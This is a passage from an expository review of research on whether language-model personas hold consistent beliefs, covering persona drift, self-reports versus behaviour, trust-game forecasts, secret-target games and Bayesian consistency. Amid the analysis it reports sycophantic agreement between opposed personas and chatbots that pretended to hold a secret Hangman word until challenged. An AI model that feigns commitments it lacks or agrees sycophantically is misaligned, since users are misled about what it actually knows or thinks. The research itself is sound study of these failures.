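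| Low ADHD | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 → 15.3 | 1.4 → 1.8 |

Models given the high and moderate personas kept describing themselves the same way but showed fewer symptoms in what they said. For the high persona, the observer rating fell by 5.5 points in GPT-5.1 but only 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without a persona, the models showed a similar gap from the start, reporting moderate symptoms on the questionnaire but displaying hardly any in their behaviour.

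The steady self-reports are weak evidence of a steady character, because the persona prompt was still in the context and the model could take its answers from there. The observers had to rely on the conversation, and each of their ratings covered all the turns so far, so the persona had probably faded more in the recent turns than the table suggests. If the ratings were simple averages over the turns, the last six turns of the high persona would have scored about 11.

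Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues give several other possible reasons for the decline. The topic may have moved away from anything that would reveal ADHD, and a bland listener gives a speaker few chances to show frustration or distraction. A human with ADHD might also seem calmer by the end of such a conversation. A human control group, or a final question likely to bring out symptoms, would help separate these explanations from a real loss of the persona.

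Self-reports can also change during a conversation. In four of the five models tested, the simulated eating disorder patients reported worse symptoms as a neutral conversation of nine exchanges went on, even though their questionnaire scores were almost identical between conversations.

Researchers call this gradual departure from an assigned role *persona drift*. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), an earlier study found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause, *attention decay*. A model weighs parts of its context differently when it chooses the next word, and as the conversation grows, the persona prompt gets less weight relative to the text after it. Training that rewards socially desirable replies may also make a model playing a difficult character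 drift towards pleasantness.

Drift towards the Assistant would fit the single-believer view, since an actor can slip out of a role. It would also fit the many-believers view if the Assistant is the easiest persona for the model to select and the prompt gradually stops selecting another one. Kovač and colleagues found that characters' values moved towards those the model expressed without a persona, which fits both views.

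The Assistant drifts too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long programming sessions and found that the size of the drift varied widely, even among models from the same company. Some models drifted almost immediately, and others after tens of steps. They changed mainly in tone and in how they presented their identity. This kind of drift is only loosely connected to belief, because a model that becomes more casual after hours of debugging may still hold the same views.

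### Leaving the description without self-contradiction

A persona can drift from its description without contradicting itself. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, by Abdulhai and colleagues, scores conversations in three ways that make this visible. One model plays a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a therapy patient, and a second model plays the other speaker. A third model, Llama 3.1 70B, acts as judge.

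- *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of the persona's lines that don't contradict its description.
- *Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines, after the first, that conflict with none of the persona's earlier lines. If one of ten lines contradicts an earlier one, the score is 8/9, or 0.89.
- *Q&A consistency* is the share of correct answers when the persona takes a multiple-choice quiz about its description during the conversation.

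Of the three measures, only line-to-line consistency measures coherence, and the judge scores it without seeing the persona's description. The other two measure fidelity to the description. Of those two, the quiz is easier to pass by copying from the description, because the persona has access to it when answering.

| Role and model | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
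| Student, Gemma 2B | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Patient, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Patient, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Patient, Qwen3-32B | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

In most of these cases, each persona's statements agreed with one another much more often than with its description. One chat partner was supposed to be Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. He introduced himself as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest, told a story about a cliff rescue, and discussed his non-profit's work in wilderness education. Two of his five lines contradicted the description, but they formed a fairly coherent life story. If the believer is whichever character the model is actually playing, this may have been a coherent believer other than Ethan.

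A persona can also get a high line-to-line score by repeating itself. Another persona, Deborah from West Virginia, was talking to a woman who praised the parks of Duluth, Minnesota. Deborah repeated the woman's sentence word for word, as if she lived there too, and then kept repeating it with small additions. Repeated lines rarely contradict each other, so a measure of coherence needs to count how many different claims a persona makes as well as how many of them conflict.

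Abdulhai and colleagues found that as conversations grew longer, Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model generally became less faithful to their persona descriptions but more consistent with their own earlier lines. They suggest that the unfaithful lines tend to agree with one another, which they take as a reason to distrust line-to-line consistency. That agreement is still worth studying as a test of the many-believers view, provided that it isn't mere repetition. The change in fidelity depended on the role. Between 10-line and 60-line conversations, the Llama model's prompt-to-line score fell from 0.74 to 0.57 when it played a patient but rose from 0.49 to 0.71 when it played a chat partner.

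### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make Llama 3.1 8B more consistent. The model produced lines of conversation, the judge scored each one against the persona's description, and the training made high-scoring lines more likely. Prompt-to-line consistency rose from 0.62 to 0.98 for chat partners, from 0.82 to 0.99 for students and from 0.66 to 0.90 for patients. Training the model to imitate existing conversations raised consistency just as much for chat partners (0.98), but barely changed it for students (0.83) and lowered it for patients (0.56).

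Fidelity responds well to training, and the trained models remained consistent with their descriptions in conversations of up to 60 lines. The effect on coherence is less certain, because the paper reports only one of its three measures, prompt-to-line consistency, for the trained models. A language model also rated the general coherence of some of their conversations, at 96% for chat partners, 90% for students and 50% for patients, but Abdulhai and colleagues give no such ratings for the untrained model. A persona that never contradicts a consistent description will also rarely contradict itself about its job or home town, but its opinions on other subjects could still conflict.

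The judge's mistakes also affect training, which rewards whatever the judge scores highly. One patient, Alex, an IT technician with severe imposter syndrome, said he felt he was on borrowed time and that one wrong move would bring everything crashing down. The judge marked this as out of character because the description says Alex attributes his success to luck, not that he fears disaster. Most readers would call it a good portrayal of imposter syndrome. A model trained by such a judge may learn to stick closely to the wording of its description rather than infer what else the character would think. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that their approach may penalise justified changes of tone or opinion.

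### The persona and the model in a whole story

These studies compare a persona's behaviour with its description or its earlier words. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead compared it with the behaviour of the same model without the persona. They used 20 recent English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and checked that none of the models knew the texts. They stopped each story a little after the halfway point, wrote a persona card listing each main character's traits, relationships and goals, and let a model play the characters from there. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played all 40 stories.

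A judge model picked out 3,846 consequential decisions. For each one, the researchers replaced the character's card with a single sentence saying it was a character in the story. They kept the character's name, location, factual memories and the story so far, and had the model decide again. The judge rated the original and new actions on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press on, oppose, or cross a line by means such as force, threats or deception. It also decided from the card which step the persona called for, sometimes allowing a neighbouring step.

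The main analysis covers 2,824 decisions by characters who still matched their cards when interviewed during the story. Depending on the model, 80% to 86% of their actions fitted the persona. The actions the models chose without the card also fitted the persona 72% to 81% of the time. The card both changed the action and produced one that fitted in only 7% of decisions for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 16% to 18% for the other models.

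Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona changes fewer than one choice in five, but their appendix supports a weaker claim. The story so far was written with the persona card in place, so the persona could still influence the decision after the researchers removed the card. On their assumptions, the true share for GPT-5.5 could be anywhere from 17% to 86%. The five-step scale also makes agreement easy. The persona called for pressing on by ordinary means in 53% of all decisions, so a model that did this whatever persona it was playing would often look in character.

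The endings are better evidence that the model has a tendency of its own. The central conflict was resolved in 39 of the 40 original stories, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Many stalled, as the characters kept their goals but avoided any irreversible step. GPT-5.5 also replayed every story without personas from the start, and these replays differed from the originals in the same way and made even less progress on the central conflict. The cards therefore made the characters somewhat bolder but didn't remove the shared caution. Some of that caution may come from the other models that ran the story world, which stayed the same throughout.

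When the persona conflicted with the model's default, the action still followed the persona 54% to 68% of the time in five of the models and 36% of the time in Gemini. When the card called for crossing a line, GPT-5.5's characters did so 64% of the time and the other models' characters 79% to 87% of the time.

The card was no more likely to change the choices of characters who described themselves accurately. One of them, Isolde, told every interviewer that her supremacy came before any moral restraint, and received full marks for matching her card. But at one decision where her card called for a forceful act, she chose something more cautious, as the model did without the card. If a single actor played all these very different characters, we would expect them to share a default. However, a model may be reluctant to write a violent act whatever its character believes about violence, so shared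 caution is weak evidence of shared beliefs.

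## Whether a persona acts on what it says

Isolde's conduct didn't match her accurate account of herself, and such a gap can be evidence that a persona doesn't believe what it says. If a man says the ice is safe but won't step onto it, we doubt that he believes it. Decision theory gives conduct an even larger role. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that its representation theorems derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences. Their requirements for a belief-like state inside a model include what *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) calls "Use", which means that the state must affect the model's behaviour. A persona could therefore give perfectly consistent survey answers and still not believe them.

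A language model's actions are hard to separate from its words because, as *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* points out, it can only produce text. Researchers therefore have to compare what a persona says about itself with what it writes when it has to make a move in a game or respond to someone who disagrees.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one task, a model resolved a moral dilemma and then faced it again after a user had stated the opposite opinion. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to the user. Across all traits and tasks, only about 24% of the links between self-reports and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those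 ran in the direction known from human studies, where chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3-235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance. According to *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), the gap between self-reports and behaviour persists even with a questionnaire designed for language models.

This evidence against belief is indirect, since an agreeable person can still hold firm on a moral question. Three other studies test consistency more directly by comparing a forecast with a choice, an opinion with a conversation about it, and a secret decision with the answers that depend on it.

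### Forecasts and choices in the trust game

The trust game has two players. The first receives $10 and sends any part of it, *s*, to the second. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player returns as much of it as they like, *r*. The players end up with:

first player = 10 − *s* + *r*

second player = 3*s* − *r*

If the first player sends $5, the second receives $15. If the second then returns $7, the first finishes with $12 and the second with $8, but if the second keeps everything, the first is left with $5. The amount sent therefore measures the first player's trust in the second.

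Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B play the first player. Each persona had an age, an education, political views and randomly assigned personality traits. Before the games, the researchers had the models predict what would happen.

For the test of individuals, a model in persona forecast how much it would send in each of six rounds, with a new $10 every time. The prompt told it that the other player would return at most $1, $3 or $5, however much they received. The model then played the game as the same persona, and the researchers calculated:

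forecast error = average over the rounds of |forecast − amount sent|

For most combinations of model and opponent, the error grew in later rounds. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose errors stayed flat or fell slightly against the two more generous opponents. Because the opponent followed a fixed rule, the forecasting persona mainly had to predict its own behaviour. But the playing persona could see the earlier rounds, while the forecasting persona had to imagine them. A sensible person might also change plans after playing a few rounds.

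Some forecasts were also poor for reasons that have little to do with the persona. Against the opponent who returned up to $5, sending $2 would have earned a $3 profit every round. One persona, a 25-year-old man from Arkansas, forecast that he would send nothing in four of the six rounds. In explaining his fourth-round forecast, he said that the other player had consistently returned $5, then that he had "not yet received any money back". This contradiction looks more like a failure to follow the game than a conflict between belief and action.

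### What the model expects of a population

Mannekote and colleagues also asked each model how groups of people would behave. For example, a model ranked four age groups by how trusting they are, or estimated how many dollars each group would send. Fifty personas then played a single round, and the researchers compared the expected ranking with the actual one using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives the median over nine attributes, including age, education and political views.

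| Question | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by trust, game not mentioned | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Rank by trust, game explained | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimate dollars sent, game explained | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game did not help. There were also large differences between attributes that the medians don't show. All three models ranked the levels of openness to experience correctly however the researchers asked, and all three got the order of education levels more wrong than right. When the question left out the game, Llama 3.1 70B ranked the age groups in exactly the reverse order of the personas' behaviour, but its ranking matched exactly when the question asked for dollars. The personas' behaviour doesn't depend on the question, so the model's stated expectation must have reversed.

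These correlations are noisy. Openness has only three levels, so a random ranking would be perfect one time in six, and with fifty personas, each age group has only a dozen or so. A second measure compared the share of the variation in dollars that each attribute explained. When asked for dollars, the models overestimated openness's share by more than 50 percentage points. But for that question the models had to imagine an experiment that controlled for other factors, whereas the simulated players differed in many ways at once, which would make any one attribute explain less of the variation.

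The population test also has a more basic problem as a test of personas. The ranking prompts told the model that it was "a researcher studying interpersonal trust", so the test compared the researcher's beliefs with the players' actions. A researcher can be wrong about how pensioners behave without any persona contradicting itself. Only the individual forecasts compare a persona with itself. The population results are more relevant to the single-believer view, because an actor with one set of beliefs about who trusts whom would presumably use them both as the researcher and as each player. The middling correlations are weak evidence against that view.

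Finally, the researchers put a ranking into the players' prompts. With the model's own ranking, the correlation with behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.40 to zero in Gemma. When the researchers altered the ranking first, the altered ranking's correlation with behaviour never exceeded 0.40, so the players did not simply follow the prompt. They could depart from the ranking without contradicting themselves, since a persona can accept that people of its age are distrustful and still be an exception.

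### From survey answers to conversations

*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) tested whether opinions given in a survey predict what happens in a conversation. The researchers used nine statements, from "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" to "Immigration is a benefit to our country", and created 4,800 personas for each. The personas differed in age, gender, region, education and type of neighbourhood, and some prompts also pushed them towards one side.

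Each persona rated its statement from 1 to 5 (its *preference*) and answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people sway it (its *openness*). The researchers call these two numbers a *latent profile*. They then chose pairs of personas with known profiles and had them discuss the statement for up to five turns each. Another language model judged how much each pair agreed, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). If personas act on their survey answers, their profiles should predict these scores.

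The revised version of the paper applies six tests to nine open models:

| Expected result | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Agreement falls as preferences move apart | 5 |
| Strongly opinionated prompts raise agreement in like-minded pairs and lower it in opposed pairs | 1 |
| Two personas who both firmly reject the statement agree more than pairs with different ratings | 0 |
| Like-minded pairs agree equally on mild and divisive topics | 0 |
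| Agreement rises with openness | 7 |
| Among firmly opposed pairs, the least open agree least | 1 |

Most models passed the first and fifth tests, which check only for broad trends. An earlier version of the paper gives more detail on how Qwen2.5-7B failed the others. Fewer than 1% of its conversations scored below 3 for agreement. Even pairs at opposite ends of the preference scale averaged about 3.6, where Mooney and colleagues expected 1.8. Two personas who both firmly rejected a statement agreed about as much as a pair who had rated it 2 and 5.

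The researchers suggest that the missing disagreement is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency of chat models to agree with whoever they are talking to. That is plausible, but the researchers assumed that opposed pairs should average 1.8, as far below the middle of the scale as pairs with identical preferences scored above it (about 4.2). Polite strangers with opposed preferences might not disagree that strongly either.

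Some of the failures may be due to scoring errors by the judge. In one of the published examples, two personas who both oppose immigration complain that it hurts the economy and takes jobs from Americans, yet the judge scores their agreement at 2 and then 1. Two others who both prefer fall to spring get a 2 throughout. The judge seems to have scored whether the speakers agreed with the statement instead of with each other. It did not always do this, since two personas who preferred mountains to beaches scored 4 and then 5. But if the error was common, shared dislike would be scored as disagreement, and every model could fail the third test whatever its personas believed.

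The third and fourth tests are also very strict. To pass the third, a pair who both rate the statement 1 must agree significantly more than a pair who rate it 4 and 5, even though 4 and 5 are nearly the same rating. The fourth allows no statistically detectable difference between topics, so with enough conversations, even a trivial difference would fail the test.

The openness score is also flawed because it counts yes answers, even though two of the nine questions ask whether the persona is comfortable disagreeing and whether it stands firm under opposition. A persona that says yes to everything therefore gets the highest score. In one example both speakers scored 9, so each claimed both to change its opinion often to suit the people it is with and to stand firm on well-researched decisions. The sixth test may be failing because the survey answers are inconsistent before any conversation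 begins.

On the first test, four of the nine models did not reliably agree less when their stated preferences were further apart. This result is harder to dismiss, because such a trend is close to the minimum we would expect from someone who acts on an opinion. A poor judge could still have obscured the trend, and checking it against human judges would show how much.

### A secret target

The personas in these two studies state their opinions, but Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, examined whether a model can stick to a decision it has never stated. They gave the model a list of ten numbers, or of ten things such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then tried to identify the choice by asking yes-or-no questions.

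After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the model there which item it had chosen. The main conversation continued without this exchange. The main measure is:

drift rate = number of changes of target ÷ number of turns

The researchers also had a language model check the visible answers for contradictions. In their illustration, the target shifts from a polar bear to a panda, but the other player would not notice because every answer so far is true of both animals.

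| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Games with contradictions, numbers | Drift rate, things | Games with contradictions, things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1, reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
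| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 0% | 33% | 2% |

The target changed at least once in almost every game. Sampling can't explain most of this, because the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Models that looked consistent did not reliably keep the same target. In the number game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a new target after every turn without visibly contradicting itself, while Seed-1.6 had the lowest drift rate but contradicted itself in 43% of games.

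Training also improved each kind of consistency with little or no effect on the other. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to those it gave when first asked. This lowered the drift rate from 37% to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. Training on the side-branch replies instead reduced the share of games with contradictions to 14% and left the drift rate at 32%.

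### What a model can commit to silently

Shanahan and colleagues predicted this behaviour in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They argued that a chatbot asked to think of an object for the user to guess never settles on one. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits its earlier answers, and it might name a different one if the response were regenerated. They think characters work the same way, with the model keeping a range of possible roles open rather than committing to one.

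Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that something like this must happen to any model that sees only the public conversation. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached the pattern "_ _ a _ _ t", which fits both "planet" and "chalet", and the player guesses N. The right reply is yes for "planet" and no for "chalet". But the model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same whichever word it supposedly chose, and the same reply can't be right for both.

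The proof assumes that the choice could have gone either way. A model that always chose "planet" after the same opening could work out its choice again at every turn and stay consistent without storing anything. Models do favour some choices in this way. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) asked 17 models to say yes or no to guesses at a number they had supposedly thought of, and the yes answers leaned heavily towards seven. However, most of the models tended to say no to every guess, so they had probably not chosen a number.

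A model keeps more than the words of a conversation, because it stores internal activations in a cache as it reads. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) explains that later processing must either use this cache or recompute its contents. The cache can carry information that the words don't contain. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations during the first exchange of a conversation and then removed the alteration, and the model could still detect it. Without such an intervention, the cache depends only on the text and the model's fixed weights, so it can preserve a choice that follows from the text but not a random choice that the model never wrote down.

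The hidden-target test is limited as evidence about belief. An Aristotle persona doesn't need to remember deciding that the Earth stands still, because it can work that out from its prompt every time, whereas nothing in the prompt determines whether the secret animal is a bear or a panda. Drift in the secret animal is therefore good evidence that the model didn't silently decide on one, but weak evidence that a persona lacks settled opinions. Opinions that a prompt leaves open, such as an extrovert's view of the police, are a harder case, because they may be no more fixed than the secret animal until the model has stated them.

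Models mostly stick to a secret decision when they can write it down privately and reread it. Baldelli and colleagues played four turns of Hangman with four models, then asked for the secret word in one copy of the conversation and asked about several possible words in other copies. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. Pass rates were 2% to 12% when the model's hidden reasoning was discarded after each turn, as it is in many chat services, and 82% to 98% when the model could reread it.

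In a second task, closer to ordinary role-play, the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness. Access to its earlier reasoning raised the pass rate from 14% to 82% for the largest Qwen model, but only from 12% to 16% for a smaller one, which often revealed the illness. These results fit the version of the many-believers view that locates the believer in the conversation, if the conversation includes the model's private notes.

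### People are inconsistent too

None of the three main studies tested people, so none has data to answer a defender of coherent personas who argues that people also fail to do what they say they will. Mannekote and colleagues compare each model only with its own expectations. Mooney and colleagues rely on theories of how people should behave, and Luo and colleagues assume that a human player would keep to the original target. Han and colleagues at least take their human patterns from published research, but they did not give people the same tasks.

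Mooney and colleagues anticipate the reply and compare groups of conversations instead of individuals. This averages out random lapses, but not habits that most people share, such as politeness. The trust game would be easy to run with people, who could forecast their choices for six rounds and then play against the same fixed opponents. Their level of error would serve as a baseline.

Even so, the reply is less convincing when the failures are all in the same direction. Personas with opposed opinions drifted towards agreement, which could come from either a habit of the Assistant or a single actor beneath the personas. The studies can't separate these explanations because none of them measures how consistent the same model is without a persona. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested models without personas and found that the beliefs of highly capable models were useful for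 predicting what they do, which suggests that results from small or older models may not apply to current ones.

Models compare less favourably with people in the hidden-target game. A person who forgets a secret word usually notices and says so. When Baldelli and colleagues tried Hangman on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in November 2025, all three kept playing as though they had a word in mind, and admitted they had none only when challenged. According to its reasoning summary, Gemini chose "galaxy" in the first turn. When asked whether the word contained an A, it said no, and its reasoning was now about "jungle".

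## Whether one underlying belief predicts many answers

The many-believers view is meant to explain why models contradict themselves, so it matters how often they do so without an assigned persona. Few of the persona experiments measured this baseline, and many used models that are now old or small. Some of the best recent evidence comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder published in September 2026. They tested whether a single number for how strongly a model believes a claim can predict its answers to many different questions about that claim.

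### Sixteen questions about each case

The cases came from three areas. In the first, a model read a patient's profile, including age, body mass index and any history of diabetes, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

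Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each area and put 16 separate questions about each case to nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The temperature was 1, and the prompts told the models to reason before answering. Three of the questions asked how likely something was: as a number, on a five-point scale, and as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 formed four sets of three. Here is one set:

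- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen the patient if a missed case costs four times as much as an unnecessary screening.

All three have the same break-even point. At a probability of 20%, the bet's average gain (4 × 0.2 points) equals its average loss (1 × 0.8 points). Someone who puts the risk at 30% should therefore say yes to all three. A model that screens the patient but declines the bet looks inconsistent, although it may just tend to decline bets.

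### One number behind every answer

The analysis assigns each case a hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1. It represents how strongly the language model believes, for instance, that the patient has kidney disease. For each yes-or-no question:

logit(chance of yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*), where *b* is greater than 0

The logit of a probability *x* is log(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)), which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. For each question, *a* measures how readily the model answers yes, and *b* measures how sharply its answer depends on its belief. Both stay the same for every case in an area, so only *z* can explain why the model screens one patient and not another. Stated probabilities vary around *z* itself, which sets the scale of *z*.

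Suppose that *a* is 2.77 and *b* is 2 for the question with the 20% threshold. The model then answers yes half the time when *z* is 20%, 80% of the time when *z* is one third, and 20% of the time when *z* is one ninth. A larger *b* makes the switch from no to yes more abrupt, and a perfect decision-maker would switch all at once at exactly 20%.

Because *b* is positive, the chance of a yes must rise with *z*. Without a restriction like this, the test would be too easy to pass, because a flexible enough formula could encode all 16 answers in the decimal places of a single number, however badly the answers conflicted. The restriction also reflects what we normally mean by belief. Anyone who would rather screen sick patients than healthy ones should become more willing to screen as the disease seems more likely. The analysis also assumes that the 16 answers are independent once *z* is known,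 so *z* must explain any correlation among them.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *a* and *b* from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements.

### Strong models are easier to predict

The main score for the predictions was *concordance*. Among pairs of patients where the model screened one and not the other, concordance is the share in which the screened patient had the higher predicted chance of being screened. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

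The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weak models scored much lower because their decisions depended only weakly on *z*. Giving each case a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions for any model. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

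The strongest models also gave similar answers when the same decision was framed as a threshold, a bet or a pair of costs. Weaker models often said yes to a bet only at a higher *z*. Smolin and Wilder found that these framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest model they examined, which also switched from no to yes close to the threshold it was given. When they fitted the formula to two framings and used it to predict answers to the third, the predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but not for the weaker ones.

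This is good evidence that strong models carry something like a degree of belief from one question to another. But the standard is lenient, since each question has its own *a* and *b*. A model that gives an event a 60% probability and usually turns down favourable bets on it still counts as coherent, as long as it turns them down less often when *z* is higher.

Concordance also compares different cases, so it is limited as a test for multiple believers. A cautious doctor and a relaxed one will agree that an 80-year-old with diabetes is at greater risk than a healthy 25-year-old. A model that switched between the two doctors would still rank most patients in the same order. The switching would make its answers harder to predict, and it could account for some of the 10% to 40% of variation that *z* doesn't explain, as could ordinary randomness. The questions were also about matters of fact,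 with the evidence in the prompt. They did not cover morals or politics, where characters differ more.

### Several lines of reasoning about one case

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief belongs to the model as a whole or to a single *instance*, meaning the model together with the text in its context. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability in five separate continuations of each piece. The first prompt didn't request a number, so the model was less likely to repeat a figure it had already written. With 30 cases in each area, this gave 750 answers per model and area.

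The 25 answers about one case can differ because the reasoning differed or because the model answered differently after identical reasoning. The measure separates the two:

share due to reasoning = variance between reasoning texts ÷ (variance between texts + variance within texts)

The share was typically about 0.5, meaning that roughly half of the variation in the probabilities stated for a case was associated with the reasoning before them. The share doesn't measure how large the variation was. If all 25 answers about a patient fell between 18% and 22%, the source of the differences would hardly matter.

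The researchers ran a second experiment to check whether these differences also affected decisions. They sampled 20 pieces of reasoning (branches) per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. They inferred *z* from answers in one branch and used it to predict answers in either the same branch or another branch of the same case. The predictions were usually still useful in another branch, but they were generally better within the same branch, sometimes by a wide margin.

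So it seems worth looking for beliefs in both the single conversation and the whole model. The differences between branches support looking in the conversation, because a view reached in one line of reasoning influences later answers that follow from it. But the branches also have similarities, which support looking in the model, or at least show that instances of the same model tend to reach similar views from the same evidence. Smolin and Wilder expected a result between the two and do not claim to have settled the question.

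The result is also compatible with a single believer whose estimates vary, just as a doctor who thinks through the same case twice might put the risk at 15% the first time and 25% the second. The model may also just repeat the conclusion in its earlier reasoning, much as it can copy earlier answers to a questionnaire.

Some of the agreement between branches may also come from the patients' profiles rather than from anything particular to the model, since any competent reader would rank the patients in much the same order. One check would be to predict one model's decisions from another model's stated probabilities. If those predicted the decisions as well as the model's own probabilities do, the agreement would be weak evidence of a belief held by either model.

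The experiment did not vary the persona, so it can't show whether two conversations with the same persona agree more closely than two with different personas, as the persona version of the many-believers view predicts. Smolin and Wilder list the persona among the possible holders of a belief, and their method could be used to test this prediction.

### Bets and updates that don't follow from beliefs

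Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (November 2025). They tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, revise their beliefs consistently and act on them.

For the first test, the researchers showed a model some of a patient's measurements and took its probability that the patient had diabetes, *p*. They then revealed the remaining measurements and took the probability again. They also obtained the model's estimates of how likely the new measurements would be if the patient had diabetes (*L*₁) and if not (*L*₀). By Bayes' rule, the second probability should be:

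updated probability = *L*₁ × *p* ÷ (*L*₁ × *p* + *L*₀ × (1 − *p*))

The models' second answers were typically about 24 percentage points from this figure for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 points from it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every model except GPT-4o, the answer based on all the measurements also predicted the real diagnosis less well than the answer based on only some.

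Part of the gap may come from how Pal and colleagues measured belief. The model had to answer with one letter, T or F, and they used the probability it gave to T as its degree of belief. But a model that puts the chance of diabetes at 60% might choose T almost every time, because T is the better answer. Suppose it gives T a probability of 99.9%, and the new measurements are ten times as likely in a healthy patient as in a diabetic one. Bayes' rule lowers 60% to 13%, so the model should switch to F. But the rule lowers 99.9% only to 99%, so the same switch looks like a huge error. The researchers also asked the models to state a probability in words, but the models often refused.

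In the second test, the models gave probabilities for 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then saw market odds for the same questions and placed bets. A model that puts an event at 60% when the market has it at 45% should bet on yes. Under every version of the test, the models bet on the side their own probabilities favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own probabilities more often than not. All but one of the seven models picked the right side every time when the event was a fair coin toss, so the inconsistency wasn't due to misunderstanding how betting works.

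Reasonable learning from the market odds should shrink a model's bet without reversing it, since a model that moved from 60% towards the market's 45% would still be above the market. The betting prompt also told the models to form their own estimate first, and fresh reasoning could have led to a different one, as it did in the branching experiment. Random changes of this kind would explain many of the mismatches, but they shouldn't make a model bet against its stated belief more than half the time. The direction of the bets was also quite stable, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 between two versions of the payoffs. The betting prompt therefore seems to have shifted the models' answers systematically. It could have brought out a different set of beliefs or a simple habit, such as favouring long shots.

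In a third test, a user challenged a model's answers, and researchers checked whether the model stood by its more confident answers more often. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, the result depended on how they measured confidence. Standing firm had a correlation of 0.64 with confidence estimated from repeated answers, but −0.89 with confidence taken from the probability of a single letter, so by the second measure the model tended to abandon the answers it was more confident in.

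Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also compared models' revised beliefs with what Bayes' rule requires. They tried several ways of having a model take in new evidence. With some, the model made nearly the right update, while with others it seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learned. The rule of thumb often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

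Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. The calculation uses the probabilities a model gives for each piece of evidence, so if those are poor, even a correct calculation will produce a poor result. An experienced doctor may likewise diagnose well but be bad at estimating how often a symptom occurs in healthy people. In such a case the model's numbers are inconsistent with one another, but its final judgement may still be a belief, and a better one than the calculation would have produced.

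### Why the studies disagree

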